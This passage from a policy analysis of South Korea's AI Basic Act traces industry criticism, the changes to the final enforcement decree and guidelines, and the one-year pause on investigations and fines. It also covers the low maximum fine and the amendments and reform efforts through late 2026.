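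ITIF argued that the rules would harm South Korea's competitiveness because companies would spend time on reports and labels that did not make AI safer. It mostly criticized Articles 31 to 36 of the Act, which it asked the Assembly to amend. It made narrower requests for the decree, such as limiting the data officials could demand. It also wanted the decree to scale the penalties in Article 42 to the seriousness of a violation, but ITIF itself described that article as punishing people who leak confidential information, not companies that break the AI rules.

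The decree added some work for companies, including the website disclosures and the extra notice for machine-readable labels, but neither BSA nor CCIA estimated what this would cost. The charge that the draft was nearly empty is therefore better supported, at least for people affected by AI that hospitals, employers and banks buy from others. The draft still imposed substantial duties on operators of high-impact systems.

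The companies had a stronger argument about time. BSA noted that companies would have less than a month between the end of the comment period and the day the Act took effect. BSA's first request in December was to suspend Articles 31 to 36, which only the Assembly could do. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reported that the Commission had already urged the Assembly on 1 September to be cautious about a bill to suspend some of the duties.

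## What changed before promulgation, and why were fines postponed?

The Ministry of Science and ICT changed little in the decree after the comment period closed, as it had promised on 24 December 2025. The clearest change concerned foreign companies. The changes to the decree helped companies less than the final guidelines, which relaxed some labeling rules, and the ministry's decision to postpone investigations and fines for at least a year.

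### The final decree

Under the November draft, a foreign company below the three size thresholds still had to appoint a domestic agent if the ministry asked it for data after an incident. The final decree instead requires an agent only if the ministry has fined the company for disobeying an order to suspend a service or correct a violation. Lawyers writing for Chambers, a legal directory, apply the new condition to "AI deployers", but Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, apply it to AI business operators in general.

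The change mostly helps small foreign companies. Suppose a start-up abroad has 50,000 Korean users a day and sells 2 billion won of AI services a year. Under the November draft, if its chatbot caused an accident, a single request for data from the ministry would have required it to appoint an agent. Under the final decree, it would have to appoint one only after the ministry issued an order, the company disobeyed it, and the ministry imposed a fine. A company that ignores an order may well also ignore the duty to appoint an agent, for which the penalty is another fine.

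The size thresholds stayed the same. The threshold of one million daily users is based on the average over the last three months of the previous year. According to Shin & Kim, the agent represents the company when it submits safety results or asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps it carry out the duties for high-impact AI.

Most of the articles that impose duties moved up by one:

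| Subject | November draft | Final decree | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Article 22 | Article 23 | None |
| High-performance AI | Article 23 | Article 24 | None; the threshold is still 10^26 operations |
| Confirming high-impact AI | Article 24 | Article 25 | None |
| Duties of high-impact operators | Article 26 | Article 27 | None; website disclosure and five-year records remain |
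| Impact assessment | Article 27 | Article 28 | None |
| Domestic agent | Article 28 | Article 29 | New fourth condition |

Law firms' summaries would not show every change in wording. Shin & Kim's account of Article 23, for example, says operators can choose between labels for people and labels for machines, but does not mention November's extra notice for hidden labels. That notice survived at least in the guidelines, according to Cho Byeo-ri (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, so the omission does not necessarily mean that the ministry restored the September wording, as BSA wanted.

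The same summaries do not identify the new article that raised the numbers of later ones, but it must come before Article 23. On 30 December, eight days after the comment period closed, the National Assembly amended the Act to reorganise the National AI Strategy Committee and support specialist staff. Both changes were due to take effect with the Act on 22 January, so the ministry had to fit the decree to the amended Act. The new article may concern the committee or specialist staff, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

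According to Digital Policy Alert, the decree's supplementary provisions also repealed the separate regulations under which the committee had worked since September, and treated the existing committee as the one described in Article 7 of the Act. This gave the committee a basis in the Act without interrupting its work.

### The last steps

Digital Policy Alert's timeline has no date for the State Council's approval of the decree, but it must have come between 24 December 2025, when the ministry was still promising to finalize the decree, and 21 January 2026, when the President signed it as Presidential Decree No. 36053. Most of the decree took effect on 22 January, and provisions on digital medical devices in its first appendix followed on 24 January.

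Companies therefore had one day between the decree's promulgation and the start of their duties. They had known most of the text since November, but could not be sure before promulgation that the ministry had kept it.

### What the guidelines changed

MSIT also published the final versions of its five guidelines in January, after about four months of comments. According to the Chambers article, the transparency guideline had the most substantial revisions.

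One revision made clear that the labeling duties apply to AI deployers, not users. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives the example of a studio that makes a film with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The studio is only a user because it supplies a film, not an AI service.

Shin & Kim's overview of the Act treats a company that develops generative AI and uses it to provide a loan-screening service as both a developer and a deployer. By the same reasoning, a developer that offers its own model directly to the public would also be a deployer, so OpenAI would have to label the output of ChatGPT and Sora.

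This meant that studios, publishers and advertisers no longer had to wonder whether each use of an AI tool made them operators. But if a studio cropped a visible label out of its film, the AI Basic Act would not require it to put the label back.

The other revision set different labeling rules for output that stays inside a service and output that people can download or share. According to the International Trade Administration, chatbots, games and virtual worlds can use logos, pop-ups or explanations in the interface, while exported content needs clearer labeling. So an image app could show an on-screen notice while someone edits a picture, but would have to mark the file when they saved it.

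The distinction partly addresses BSA's complaint about services that generate content continuously. It also applies the stricter rule where the risk of deception is greater, since a person using a chatbot usually knows it is one, while someone who receives a forwarded video may not know where it came from.

Putting these rules in guidelines let the ministry add detail without rewriting the decree, but guidelines are not law. A lawyer told Cho that the Act does not distinguish between visible and invisible labels and that this caused confusion. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, made a similar point about high-impact AI and wanted the test for a "significant" effect in an Act or binding decree so that companies could predict how it would apply to them.

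Questions to the ministry's help desk suggest that the guidelines did not settle these matters. By late September 2026 the desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 (46%) about transparency and 117 (25%) about whether a system was high-impact. These figures don't measure how many companies were breaking the rules, and some of the companies that asked were probably more careful than others.

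### How the grace period grew

Industry had asked for a delay almost as soon as the government promulgated the Act. At a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, Park Seong-ho, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked for the measures promoting AI to start first and for the regulations to have a grace period of two to three years. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports that Park also worried that a competitor could trigger an inspection with a false complaint. The ministry had said it would use its investigative powers only to the minimum extent.

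At least one lawmaker later proposed delaying implementation until January 2029, according to Seungmin Helen Lee. The three-year delay would have matched the longest period Park had mentioned.

The ministry chose to postpone penalties and keep the duties. Its position developed in stages:

| Date | What the ministry offered |
|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | A guidance period before fines, with no fixed length |
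| 12 November 2025 | No fines for at least one year |
| 24 December 2025 | Flexible enforcement, but no suspension of the duties |
| January 2026 | No investigations or fines for at least one year, except in serious cases |

*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported the refusal in December. Only the Assembly could have suspended the duties, but the ministry could decide how strictly to enforce them. Yoo and Lee both describe the November promise as part of the draft decree, but Shin & Kim refer readers to the ministry's press releases for the final policy. If the grace period rests only on those press releases, the ministry can extend or end it without another legislative notice.

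The grace period became much broader when it was extended to cover investigations as well as fines. Under the Act, the ministry can directly fine a company that fails to tell users in advance about its use of AI or fails to appoint a domestic agent. But if a company fails to label AI output or neglects its high-impact duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. A pause on fines alone would still have let officials inspect companies and issue orders. Shin & Kim describe the final policy as pausing corrective orders too, which leaves very little ordinary enforcement.

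The ministry kept an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The published examples do not show how serious a violation must be. For example, a hiring system that unfairly rejected women would harm a fundamental right, but it is unclear whether one such case would justify an investigation.

The grace period also weakens the new condition for appointing a domestic agent, which applies only to companies fined for disobeying an order. The ministry will rarely issue such orders or fines during the grace period, so a foreign company below the size thresholds is unlikely to need an agent until at least 22 January 2027.

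### Were companies ready?

MSIT said the grace period was meant to reduce confusion and give companies time to prepare. A December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports Korean start-ups, provided some evidence for this reasoning. Lee reports that 98% of the 101 Korean AI start-ups surveyed did not feel ready to comply with the Act.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Lee does not report the exact wording of the question or how Startup Alliance chose the companies, so the result may not represent all Korean AI start-ups. Start-ups also had an interest in a delay. In December nobody could have prepared fully, since the ministry had not yet issued the final decree or guidelines. The survey is better evidence for a period of adjustment after January than for the longer delay that industry had requested.

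Lee also notes that the Act applies to companies of every size, although small ones rarely have their own legal or compliance teams. Lee cites the EU's experience as another reason for South Korea's grace period. The EU had to delay parts of its AI Act even though it had allowed more time and introduced the law in stages.

### The criticism that the law lacks force

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. This is 0.3% of AI sales for a foreign company that just meets the AI sales threshold of 10 billion won, and 0.003% of total sales for one that just meets the total sales threshold of 1 trillion won. Lee argues that this would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies, and compares it with the EU's maximum of €35 million. That comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the EU reserves its maximum for banned uses of AI and the Korean Act bans none, but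 the Korean fine would still be far smaller than the EU's lower penalties.

Lee gives the example of Grok, the xAI model that people used in January 2026 to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. In Lee's account, the AI Basic Act would only require xAI to label the images and allow a fine of up to 30 million won if it didn't. Even this seems to overstate the ministry's power, because a missing label leads first to a corrective order. But outside the Act, South Korea also punishes people who make sexual deepfakes, with penalties that include prison.

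Some large companies welcomed the approach. In October 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells AI and cloud services in South Korea, praised the country's first year under the Act as a model for other regulators because it had focused on guidance over punishment, according to Shim Jae-min (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. AWS is not a neutral judge, since it might otherwise face inspections.

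A one-year grace period was reasonable given how late the rules were. The low fine is a weakness that will outlast the grace period unless the Assembly changes the Act. Lee recommends enforcing the Act in stages with higher penalties instead of extending the grace period.

### After January 2026

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. The amendment of 30 December 2025, promulgated on 20 January 2026 as Act No. 21311, reorganised the Strategy Committee and strengthened support for AI innovation, public-sector use and vulnerable groups. It left the disputed duties and penalties unchanged (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*).

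Several provisions needed further rules, so the ministry opened a legislative notice for an amended decree on 21 May 2026. This was 61 days before the provisions had to take effect, ten days fewer than the ministry had allowed for the original decree. The government approved the amended decree on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), and it came into force on 21 July.

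The amended decree mainly concerns support. Its list of "AI-vulnerable" groups includes older people, people with disabilities and people on low incomes, as well as job seekers, farmers, women returning to work and employees of smaller companies outside the Seoul area. Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* reports that the decree also sets out which AI products public bodies should consider first when they buy goods and services. Under the amended Act, officials are liable for losses from such purchases only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. On the day the amendment took effect, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported that companies were still complaining about the criteria for high-impact AI.

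Pressure to revise the duties themselves began before the Act took effect. Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor at Gachon University, argued that unclear regulation was worse than strict regulation. In Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Choi criticised the definition of high-impact AI for mixing systems that have a significant effect with systems that pose a risk. The association of AI lawyers that Choi led had already sent the Assembly proposed amendments.

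MSIT set up a research group on improving the Act in late March 2026, a month later than planned. DigitalToday reported that the group had more than 40 experts recommended by academic organisations, industry associations, civic groups and the Strategy Committee. One of its three subcommittees represents civil society. By contrast, published descriptions of the 2025 task force do not mention civic groups as members.

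In September a smaller working group began turning the research group's ideas into draft articles. An official told ZDNet Korea (*AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*, 2026) that the working group may offer two or more versions of an article where members strongly disagree. The group is also considering AI agents and physical AI, such as robots. The ministry planned to pursue the reforms in the last quarter of 2026.

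Members of the Assembly did not wait for the group. They introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Several of them return to arguments from the consultation:

- Kim Woo-young's bill would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labeling. BSA had asked for a similar exemption.
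- Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would make developers add machine-readable labels and deployers add labels that people can notice.
- Jeon Jong-deok's bill would treat AI as high-impact if it strongly affected decisions about workers' jobs, tasks or management.

The bill to divide the labeling duties was still in committee in late September. A separate amendment on sharing training data from government projects passed in October, as Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported.

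On 6 November the Strategy Committee adopted principles for future AI laws. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four-year term. The committee wanted ministries to amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and to clarify companies' current duties before adding more. The exception was defence and national security, where it favoured a separate law because the AI Basic Act does not apply, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

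The principles do not specify when fines will begin. The minimum grace period ends on 22 January 2027, and as of early December 2026 the ministry does not appear to have announced whether it will extend the period.
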